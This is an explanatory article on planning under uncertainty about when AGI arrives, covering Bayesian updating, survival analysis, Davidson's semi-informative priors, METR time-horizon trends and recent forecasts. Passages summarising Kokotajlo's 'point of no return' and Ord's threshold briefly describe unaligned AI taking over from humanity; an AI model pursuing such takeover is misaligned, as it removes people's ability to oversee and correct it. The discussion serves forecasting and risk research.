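# Planning when the arrival date of AGI is uncertain

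## AGI arrival as a probability distribution, and why a planner needs one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches capable humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody knows when it will arrive, and well-informed forecasters give dates decades apart. Yet students, research funders and legislators must make commitments now that will take years to produce results. One way to handle this uncertainty is to plan with a timeline distribution rather than a single year. A timeline distribution is the probability that a person assigns to each possible arrival date, including "never". The planner then considers how well each plan would work under each possibility, and how much weight to give that possibility.

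A planner who works like this is a Bayesian, after the eighteenth-century minister Thomas Bayes. Bayesians hold degrees of belief, numbers between 0 and 1 that express how likely a hypothesis seems to them, and revise these by Bayes' rule when evidence comes in:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the probability of hypothesis H before seeing evidence E, P(E | H) is the probability of E if H is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of E. Suppose a planner assigns a 30% probability to AGI arriving within five years, then sees a result that is twice as likely if that hypothesis is true as if it is false. The new probability is (2 × 0.3) / (2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.7), or about 46%.

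To choose between plans, the planner takes the value V that a plan would have under each arrival date, multiplies it by the probability of that date, and adds up the results:

EV(plan) = sum over all dates t, and "never", of P(arrival at t) × V(plan, t)

The planner chooses the plan with the highest expected value (EV), which depends on the probability of each arrival date and how good the plan's outcome would be if AGI arrived then. Both are judgements, and there is no track record to check the probabilities against because AGI has never arrived before. Critics can fairly complain that the method makes guesses look more precise than they are. The usual answer is that someone who starts a six-year doctorate is already betting on when AGI will arrive, and that writing the bet down makes it easier to dispute.

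Many people pick the plan they would least regret rather than the one with the highest expected value. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, considers this a mistake in the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). He argues that years spent on a project that AI then makes obsolete would feel foolish, but the project may still have been the best choice in expectation.

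### Timelines to what?

A probability distribution over AGI arrival dates has to specify what counts as arrival, and forecasters who use the same words often mean different events. Even one forecaster's dates for different milestones can be years apart. In April 2026, Eli Lifland of AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had a median (the date by which he thinks arrival is as likely as not) of mid-2030 for an "Automated Coder". AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines that milestone as the point where an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. At the start of the year, his median for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was January 2035, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). In April he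 moved that date about a year and a half earlier, which was still about three years after his date for the Automated Coder.

By a loose enough standard, AGI has already arrived. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord mentions a February article in *Nature* which argued that current frontier systems should count as AGI. He sets the bar higher but accepts that the matter is debatable.

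Ord forecasts the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings civilisational change. Such AI might be able to take over from humanity if its goals turned out wrong, or might have made half of all people permanently unemployable, or doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chose this threshold for planning because people want most plans to pay off before it is reached, and plans that mature later are likely to be badly disrupted.

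The deadline can fall earlier than any such milestone. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), argued that people trying to reduce AI risk should care about the "point of no return", the day they lose the ability to change the outcome much. In one of his examples, a company has a superhuman system that nobody knows how to align, rivals will soon build their own, and it is already too late to persuade them of the danger, even though the takeover might be years away. In another, weaker AI makes so much money across the economy that political opposition blocks any slowdown. Kokotajlo grants that people might lose influence gradually over several years, which would make even the point of no return a simplification.

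For other plans, the disruption comes well after the technology. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when it actually does half of them. It gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. So two people with the same beliefs about the technology may need distributions for different events. A safety researcher whose results must shape the first very powerful systems should estimate when the point of no return will come. Someone training as an accountant for the salary cares more about when firms will stop hiring accountants.

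Ord's threshold is vague, and one part of it could be met without another. For example, technological progress might double in speed while most people keep their jobs. A checkable milestone, such as AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs, makes forecasts easier to score. But then the date depends on the hardest 1% of those jobs, and the planner still has to guess how far that date is from the one that matters. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can use the idea of the cloud to plan a route, and its boundary becomes unclear only when there is mist around them.

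### Density, survival and hazard

Once the event is defined, T is the number of years from now until it happens. The mathematics comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, such as how long patients live after a diagnosis. *Survival Models* (Rodríguez, 2010) gives the standard functions in continuous time, but whole years are usually precise enough for planning.

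- The density f(t) describes how probability spreads over the possible dates. The chance of arrival between two dates is the area under f between them. In whole years, the equivalent is P(T = t), the chance that arrival falls in year t.
- The cumulative probability F(t) = P(T ≤ t) is the chance that AGI has arrived within t years.
- The survival probability S(t) = P(T > t) = 1 − F(t) is the chance that it has not. In a clinical trial, as Rocke (2024), in *Basic Quantities and Models*, explains, this is the fraction of the original patients still alive at time t.
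- The hazard h(t) is the chance of arrival in the next year, given none so far: h(t) = [S(t) − S(t + 1)] / S(t). In continuous time it becomes a rate, f(t) / S(t).
- The lead time L of a plan is the time from starting it to its having an effect. The chance that the plan takes effect before AGI arrives is S(L).

The simplest example is a constant hazard of 10% a year. Each year that begins without AGI has a 90% chance of ending without it, so the probability that AGI has not arrived after t years is S(t) = 0.9^t.

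| Year t | Arrival in that year | F(t) | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 9% | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 6.6% | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 3.9% | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 1.4% | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The second column shrinks even though the hazard stays at 10%. AGI can arrive in year 10 only if it hasn't arrived in the previous nine years, which has a probability of 39%, and a tenth of that is 3.9%. People who confuse the two quantities can wrongly conclude from the falling column that AGI is becoming less imminent. If AGI hasn't arrived by the start of year 10, the probability that it arrives within the next year is still 10%, the same as today.

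Ord puts the lead time of a book, for example, at about five years, which covers planning it, winning a contract, writing, publication, and a year or more for readers to act on it. Under the constant hazard, a book begun today has a 59% chance of having its effect before AGI. Ord gives transformative AI only about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so S(5) is about 0.8 on his distribution.

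A constant hazard also implies that AGI is certain to arrive eventually, since 0.9^t falls towards zero. A planner who assigns a 20% probability to AGI never arriving can write S(t) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9^t. Survival at ten years then rises from 0.35 to 0.48. The hazard falls from 8% in the first year to 5.8% in the eleventh, because each year without AGI makes it more likely that AGI will never arrive.

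### Mode, median and mean

When people reduce a distribution to one date, they usually give the mode (the most likely year), the median (the date by which arrival has a 50% chance) or the mean (the average of all dates, weighted by probability). With the constant 10% hazard, the mode is the first year, the median is about six and a half years out, and the mean is ten years out. Three people with this same distribution in mind could each quote a different one of these dates and think they disagreed.

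The arrival date has no finite mean if "never" has any positive probability, because the average then includes an infinite wait. Even if AGI is certain to arrive, the mean depends heavily on the latest dates. Moving the last 10% of probability from 2060 to 2160 delays the mean by ten years but leaves the median unchanged. The median is finite as long as "never" has less than a 50% chance. A planner can still calculate a plan's expected value, because this averages the plan's value across arrival dates, and the plan has a finite value even if AGI never arrives.

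Kokotajlo's own forecast shows how much these summaries can differ from the belief they summarize. He is known for expecting AGI early, largely because he co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The distribution of his that Ord reproduced in March 2026 is for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its mode, the single most likely year, is 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

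His views have since changed. The AI Futures Project's April update moved the group's medians for this milestone about a year and a half earlier. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved them slightly earlier again in August. It also made the forecast conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government slowdown. A planner who thinks a slowdown is possible therefore has to put some probability on dates later than the August forecast gives.

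Confusing a forecast's mode with its median has already caused trouble. *AI 2027* kept its story in 2027 because that year was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction, although his median had moved to 2028 before publication, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. When AI Futures Project published a new model some months later, newspapers including the *Guardian* and the *Independent* compared the old mode with the new model's output at median settings and reported a delay. The forecasts had lengthened, but by less than that comparison suggests. On the project's figures, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved later by roughly two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026. Counting from the 2027 mode adds about another year that doesn't reflect any change in his view.

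### What planning on a single year loses

Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term, which is useful for anyone whose plan depends on who governs. In that passage he calls the event transformative AI, though the distribution is for expert-level AI. The first column of figures below is his, and the other two follow by arithmetic.

| Presidential term | Chance of arrival | Still no AGI at the end | Chance of arrival if none before |
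|---|---|---|---|
| Current, to January 2029 | 28% | 72% | 28% |
| Next, 2029–2033 | 35% | 37% | 49% |
| The one after, 2033–2037 | 13% | 24% | 35% |
| Later | 24% | | |

Spreading the last column evenly over the years in each term gives a yearly hazard of about 11%, then 15%, then 10%. The constant 10% in the earlier example is therefore not far from what a prominent short-timelines forecaster believed in early 2026.

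AGI is most likely to arrive in the next term, but the probability of that is only 35%, so a planner who assumed it would probably be wrong. Suppose a ministry can fund one of two programmes, with invented scores for how much good each would do. The first is a licensing regime that is designed around the next term and will not be ready before 2029. The second divides the money between emergency measures that can be ready within a year and slower work on institutions.

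| | Current term (28%) | Next term (35%) | The one after (13%) | Later (24%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing regime | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 4.63 |
| Divided programme | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5.83 |

A ministry that treats AGI's arrival next term as certain compares the licensing regime's 10 points with the divided programme's 7 and funds the licensing regime. If it counted every term in which AGI might arrive, it would fund the divided programme, which scores 1.2 points higher overall, or about a quarter more. Most of that difference comes from the current term, where the licensing regime achieves nothing.

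Hedging is not always the best choice under the full distribution. If the licensing regime scored 14 in the next term instead of 10, its expected value would be 6.03 and the ministry should fund it despite its gaps. Specialising in one period can be right when the payoff there is large enough, or when a planner has unusual power to change the outcome in that period. The planner can only find this out by calculating the expected value of each option across all the periods.

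Ord gives the example of a town beside a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. Earthworks to divert the lava would take too long to help in the first case, so the town needs an evacuation plan. But if it prepares only for evacuation and the volcano doesn't erupt for a decade, it will have wasted the time it had to build the earthworks. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he directs this example at ministers who take "we don't know" as permission to assume whichever date suits them.

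A single date is also easily misunderstood. Ord thinks almost everyone would hear "four years" as something like "between three and five", when Kokotajlo meant a 10% chance within one year and a 10% chance beyond twenty-five. If the named year passes without AGI, listeners may dismiss both the forecaster and the warning.

People still need deadlines, because a fixed date concentrates effort and nobody can organise a working week around a probability distribution. A planner can derive a deadline from the distribution after deciding how much risk of being late to accept. Under the constant 10% annual hazard, someone who wants an 80% chance of finishing before AGI has about two years, and someone who accepts a 50% chance has about six and a half.

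## Starting from a prior based on years without success

The 10% yearly hazard used so far was only an illustration, and a planner needs a way to choose a realistic one. One way is to start with a prior distribution that ignores what is known about AI systems' capabilities, then update it with that knowledge. The planner can then see how much the final answer depends on evidence about capabilities.

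Davidson (2021) built such a prior in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth meeting usually taken as the start of AI research. Once a year, this person hears how much research and computing power has gone into AI and whether AGI exists yet. Davidson asked what they should have believed in 2021 about when AGI would arrive. His definition of AGI required the software to cost no more than a human doing the same work.

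He started from the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Here the rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance p of success, and assumes that before any trials, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). By the end of 2020, 64 yearly trials had failed, so the rule gave a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021 and about a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

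But the same rule would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. The ten-year figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. It is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly ones. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and Laplace's rule doesn't account for this.

### The four inputs

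Davidson kept Laplace's approach but let the planner choose four inputs. He called the result "semi-informative" because common sense and historical comparisons guide the choices.

- The trial is the unit of effort that might produce AGI. The simplest is a calendar year.
- The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the chance that the very first trial succeeds. It expresses how hard AGI looked before anyone had tried.
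- The regime start is the date from which failures count. Failure before then should tell the planner little about the chance of success afterwards.
- The number of virtual successes, v, sets how firmly the planner holds the first-trial probability. With a higher v, each failure changes the estimate less.

After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is:

P(success on next trial) = 1 / (N + n/v)

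Laplace's rule is the case N = 2 and v = 1. To choose v, Davidson considered how far 50 years of failure should lower an initial estimate of 1/100. With v = 0.1, the estimate drops to 1/600, which he thought was far too large a change. With v = 10, it barely moves, to 1/105, and with v = 1 it falls to 1/150. He favoured values of v between 0.5 and 1.

Behind the formula is a beta distribution, a flexible curve that describes the planner's uncertainty about p. The planner begins as if they had already seen v successes and v(N − 1) failures, and adds each real failure to the count. The number of trials until the first success then follows what statisticians call a beta-geometric distribution. When v = 1, the chances of failing in successive trials multiply and nearly everything cancels, leaving a rule simple enough for mental arithmetic:

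P(AGI within the next m trials) = m / (N − 1 + n + m)

### The calendar-year case

Davidson's central estimate assumed a first-trial probability of 1/300, a start in 1956 and one virtual success. By the end of 2020, 64 yearly trials had failed, and 16 more would follow by the end of 2036. These assumptions give a chance of AGI by then of 16 / (299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379, or 4.2%.

If 2026 also ends without AGI, there will have been 70 failures, with ten trials left. The chance of success in those ten trials is then 10/379, or 2.6%. Most of the fall comes from the shorter window, because the chance of success in the next single year falls only from 1/364 to 1/370.

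The middle column below shows Open Philanthropy's published results for other first-trial probabilities, and the last column shows the results of the same formula at the end of 2026.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, seen from end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, seen from end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/3000 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

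On this model, researchers' failure to build AGI since the 1950s is weak evidence that it is far off, though people sometimes treat it as conclusive. Someone who began with Laplace's very optimistic prior would still have given AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2036. Someone whose answer was 1% must have thought from the outset that AGI would probably take many centuries, because 64 failures barely change a first-trial probability of 1/1000.

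### Choosing the first-trial probability

The first-trial probability matters more than any other input and is also the hardest to justify. Davidson based it on four reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble the development of AGI in some way.

He gave most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field has set out to build. His list of 11 past achievements had a median completion time of 75 years. To allow for the failures the list leaves out, he gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving within its first 100 years of effort, which corresponds to a 1/300 chance in the first year. A more optimistic reading, a 50% chance within 50 years, gives 1/50.

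The best data came from mathematics, where a notable open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of research. But proving a theorem is not much like building AGI, and he considered this the least informative class. The other two classes set upper limits. If two technologies in history have transformed work and society as AGI might, the yearly chance of AGI should be below about 1 in 130. If scientists in 2020 were pursuing ten transformative technologies, a first-trial probability above 1 in 100 for each would imply more breakthroughs in the next decade than he found believable.

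Davidson called all of these arguments fairly weak and said that a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more in either direction. A factor of three puts the 2036 figure, seen from 2020, anywhere from about 1.6% to 8.9%. His reviewers suggested further classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and cheap gold from lead, and the long gap between Babbage's designs for a computer and Turing's work. He did not calculate what these would imply. The formula can't settle which comparison is right, so someone who rejects the chosen classes has good reason to reject the 4% too.

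The classes are also too vague to distinguish between milestones. "Ambitious technology" fits software that replaces programmers about as well as software that replaces everyone, although forecasters expect the two to arrive years apart. The method has no track record either. Davidson suggested testing it on technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter in the twentieth century, but left that for future work.

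Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a helpful visual guide, misstates Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%. His best guess was 1/300, and 4% is the probability of AGI by 2036 that he calculated from it. Readers who run the calculation with 4% as the first-trial probability will get about 15% for 2036.

### Choosing the start date

One could also start counting the years without success in 2000, when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to the human brain's, or in 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought with symbols. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the probability of AGI by 2036, as estimated in 2020, is 4.8% for a start in 2000 and 2.3% for a start in 1650. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, it is 12% and 3.3%. The start date therefore matters more to a planner who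 initially thought AGI looked fairly easy, because each year of failure lowers their estimate more.

A sceptic might start the count in 5000 BC instead of 1956, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since then. This makes little difference to a planner whose first-trial probability is near 1/300, provided years are weighted by technological progress. When Davidson weighted them this way, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 amounted to about 139 modern years, and the answer was 3.1%. Keeping the 1956 start and lowering the first-trial probability to 1/439 gives the same result. Counting every year since 5000 BC as a full trial reduces the answer to about 0.2%, but a year in the ancient world saw far less technological progress than a year today.

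### Counting research and computing power

Counting each calendar year as one trial gives 1960 and 2020 equal weight, although the field grew enormously in between. Davidson's second version therefore defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years that have gone into AI. Using a percentage makes sense if each doubling of that total brings roughly the same amount of progress.

To set the first-trial probability, he assumed that the calendar-year figures suit a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930. Judging by the number of published papers, AI was growing at about 11%, so each calendar year counts as about two and a half trials. The 64 past years then count as 160 failures, and the 16 years to 2036 count as 40 further trials. The earlier formula gives a good approximation of the chance of success by 2036, which is 40 / (299 + 160 + 40),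 or 8%. The chance doubles rather than rising two and a half times because faster growth adds past failures as well as future trials.

The third version counts 1% increases in the computing power used for the largest training run to date. Davidson used data from image recognition to convert between research and computing power. Better algorithms had cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 44 in seven years, while total researcher-years had roughly doubled. He therefore treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computing power. The resulting chance of AGI by 2036 was 7% if the largest training run by then cost $100 million, and 13% if it cost $100 billion.

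He also tried estimates based on biology, such as the computation a brain performs in its first 30 years, or that all nervous systems performed over evolution. Averaging these with the first method raised the figure to 15%. Part of the increase comes from a later start date, because the evolutionary version ignores all failures before training runs reached the equivalent of two weeks of brain activity. So the 15% depends on speculative biology and on ignoring decades of failure, as well as on the growth of computing power.

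### How the central estimate reached 8%

Davidson gave each of the three versions an initial weight of 30% and left 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then updated these weights by Bayes' rule, which shifted weight away from versions that had made AGI by 2020 more likely and towards those that had made it less likely. In a smaller example, if a planner starts with an 80% weight on the calendar-year version and 20% on "impossible", 64 years of failure raise the weight on "impossible" to 23%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 3.2%.

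His full mixture gave a 7.5% chance of AGI by 2036, which he reported as about 8%, and a 20% chance by 2100. For 2036, cautious choices throughout gave about 1% and aggressive ones 18%. He acknowledged that he set the weights by intuition. He also calculated that if AGI had still not arrived by 2025, the central estimate for 2036 would drop to 4.6%. That estimate is now more relevant than the original 7.5%, though it keeps his 2021 assumptions about how fast research and computing power would grow.

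### The long tail

As of 1956, the calendar-year prior gives a 20% chance that AGI takes more than 1,200 years of effort and a 3% chance that it takes more than 10,000. With half a virtual success, those probabilities rise to 33% and 12%.

The mean waiting time is infinite, even though this version treats AGI as certain to arrive eventually. The mean is the sum of the survival probabilities S(t) over all future years, and from the end of 2020 these are:

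S(t) = 363 / (363 + t)

For large t the terms shrink only as fast as 1/t, and a sum of such terms grows without limit. This happens because the planner is uncertain about p. If p is one in a million, AGI takes a million years on average, and the prior gives tiny values of p enough weight that these long waits dominate the average. The mean is infinite when v is 1 or less, which includes all the values Davidson favoured, and finite when v is above 1.

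As with a distribution that includes "never", a planner can still calculate the expected value of each plan.

### Simpler priors

The simplest alternative is a constant hazard. If the planner were certain that the yearly chance was 1/300, the probability of AGI between the end of 2020 and the end of 2036 would be 1 − (299/300)^16, or 5.2%. This differs from 4.2% only because the planner learns nothing from the 64 failures. The difference is larger at a first-trial probability of 1/100, where a constant hazard gives 15% and learning from the failures gives 8.9%. A constant hazard is easy to explain, and the mean wait is a finite 300 years. But failures never change the estimate, so after 10,000 years of failed effort the planner would still put the probability of success in the next year at 1/300.

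A mixture of hazard rates fixes this with little mathematics. Suppose a planner in 1956 thought the yearly chance of AGI was equally likely to be 5%, 1% or 0.1%. After 70 years without AGI, the planner applies Bayes' rule by multiplying the weight on each rate by the probability of 70 failures in a row at that rate.

| Yearly hazard | Weight in 1956 | Chance of 70 failures | Weight at end of 2026 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
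|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33% | 2.8% | 1.9% | 40% |
| 1% | 33% | 49% | 34% | 9.6% |
| 0.1% | 33% | 93% | 64% | 1.0% |

Averaging the last column, weighted by the column before it, gives a 4.7% chance of AGI by 2036. Without the update, the chance would be 17%. The beta-geometric prior is the same calculation with a continuous range of hazards instead of three. The three-hazard version has a finite mean wait, about 675 years, because it excludes any hazard below 0.1%. That exclusion is arbitrary, but the planner can see it in the table and dispute it.

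In all these priors, the yearly hazard stays level or falls unless trials become more frequent. Someone who thinks the field is approaching AGI step by step would expect the hazard to rise, and would also respond differently to further years without success. Davidson tested one version of this objection by supposing that AGI requires two independent achievements. With the chance of AGI within the first 100 years held fixed, this assumption raised the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, because it moved probability from the early decades to later ones.

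That result assumes the planner has no idea how many achievements are still missing. If they know that several are, the probability can be much lower. Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of finishing by 2036 if one achievement is missing. Multiplying the 20% chances for each achievement gives 4% for two and 0.8% for three, but this is valid only if the achievements are independent. If a single advance could supply all three, 0.8% is far too low.

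### What the prior leaves out

We can't know how many achievements are missing without looking at what AI can do, which Davidson deliberately left out of his prior. He didn't use test results, the speed of recent progress or the opinions of AI researchers. In 2021 he thought this made the prior's near-term probabilities too high, since AI systems were then nowhere near AGI.

His 2021 figures are a historical starting point. They leave out evidence about capabilities, which by 2026 has moved forecasts far above them. According to Epoch AI's summary, his central distribution didn't reach a 10% chance of AGI until around 2044, and its median was after 2100. Ord's 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years is far higher, and he is more cautious than the AI Futures Project's forecasters.

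Bayes' rule shows how much evidence that shift requires. From the end of 2026, the calendar-year prior gives AGI a 5/374 chance of arriving within five years, or 1.3%. To raise that to 20%, a planner must think that current AI capabilities are about 18 times as likely if AGI is less than five years away as if it is not. The required factor is smaller for the versions of the prior that count research or computing power. Someone who doubts that benchmark scores and product launches are such strong evidence should hold a lower probability than Ord's, or explain why 1/300 was too pessimistic to begin with.

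## Combining models, surveys and expert forecasts into one wide distribution

Forecasters who give AGI much higher odds than that prior mostly start from a measured trend in what AI systems can do. The one they cite most often comes from METR, which tests frontier AI systems. METR estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its tasks, most of them in software and research, then fits a curve showing how each system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the task length at which that curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon in the same way.

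### From a trend to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace, the time left until it reaches a required level is:

time left = doubling time × log2(required horizon / current horizon)

According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours in early 2026. AI Futures Project reported that in April Kokotajlo thought the Automated Coder milestone required an 80% horizon of one year. A year is about 2,000 working hours, or 500 times four hours, so the horizon had to double about nine more times. At his estimate of four months per doubling, that would take three years, until early 2029. His actual median was mid-2028, because in his model the trend can also speed up.

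The date depends most on the doubling time. METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days over the full series going back to GPT-2, which moves the date to late 2030. An outside analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 110 days. It also predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power.

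An error in the required horizon shifts the forecast date less, because the date depends only on the horizon's logarithm. Kokotajlo lowered his required horizon from three years to one, which brought his date forward by only about six months. But it isn't clear that any horizon would be long enough, which AI Futures Project lists among the method's "huge weaknesses".

The current horizon is also uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, as the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out. That range covers 3.7 doublings, or 15 months of progress at Kokotajlo's pace. The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving too few failures to show its limit. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The results have also become more sensitive to how METR analyses them. In March, METR (2026) described a correction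 to its curve-fitting that cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. That cut equals less than six weeks of progress at the same pace, so the shortage of hard tasks is the bigger problem.

A horizon measured on software is also weak evidence about other work. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision, which would put those tasks about two years behind if they improve at the same rate. Length may not be the right measure of difficulty either. OpenAI tested models on paid freelance programming jobs and found that a job's price, which should roughly track the hours it takes, didn't predict whether a model would succeed. Someone forecasting AGI needs a date for the cognitive tasks that AI is slowest to master, and METR's main trend doesn't provide one.

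Naam objects that the trend fails even for AI research. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their employees' real work. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, even after he raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times longer.

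Part of that gap is unsurprising, since METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, a forecaster could add five doublings, or 20 months, and otherwise keep the same method. But Naam finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. If that continues, the four-month doubling time is wrong for real work, and adding a fixed delay won't correct the forecast. A few months of data from one company can't settle this, but they are a good reason not to rely on the benchmark alone.

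### How much AI speeds up AI research

In August AI Futures Project added a method that doesn't use horizons. Its main input is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the forecasters assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

time left = doubling time × log2((required uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

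Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a required uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The uplift's excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. The rows below change one input at a time, using other values the project discussed.

| Inputs | Doublings | Months from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
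| Current uplift of 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

The current uplift is the weakest input. The 4 is an average from a survey of Anthropic staff, who may overrate their tools. The 1.04 is the bottom of a range from a METR study, and METR thought its results were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. One reader of the update raised the more basic objection that a speedup for human programmers, however large, doesn't show that AI can work without them.

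The project's full model adds a feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. It also combines the uplift method with two others, which extrapolate time horizons and AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the forecasters had chosen the inputs for all three themselves, and they acknowledged that they might have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

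In November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, which tested the feedback loop. Since October 2025, the company's models had improved on its internal capabilities index at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) used METR's report to estimate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In the August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance even under Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive.

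Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling researchers' output. AI capabilities grow through more computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, better methods have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both experiments and researchers' labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. The easy ideas also run out sooner, so Cotra guesses that labour now has to speed up about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

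The match is encouraging but weak, because the calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If labour accounted for a third of the research input instead of half, the range would rise from 4–9 to 8–27.

Outsiders can't check much of the evidence either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. Naam, however, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. The dispute matters for forecasting when AGI will arrive because acceleration from increased spending will fade when a company's budget stops growing, while acceleration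 from AI may lead to further acceleration.

### The newest forecasts and why they differ

Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts on 10 November, and all of them expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their separate extrapolations for the AI researcher range from February 2027 to mid-2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger TheZvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

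Larger groups gave later dates, though they answered before METR's November report. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the results of a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026 with a panel of experts and with superforecasters (people with excellent records on shorter-range questions). Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has separate questions for a weaker and a stronger form of general AI.

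| Forecaster | Event | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher, if nobody deliberately slows progress | November 2026 | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all tasks, if nobody deliberately slows progress | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, about 1,800 people | "Weakly general AI" | July 2026 | August 2028 |
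| Metaculus, about 1,900 people | "First general AI system" | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Ord, in Forethought | Transformative AI | March 2026 | Median 2038 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, if AGI arrives before 2100 | April–May 2026 | Median 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | April–May 2026 | Median 2050 |

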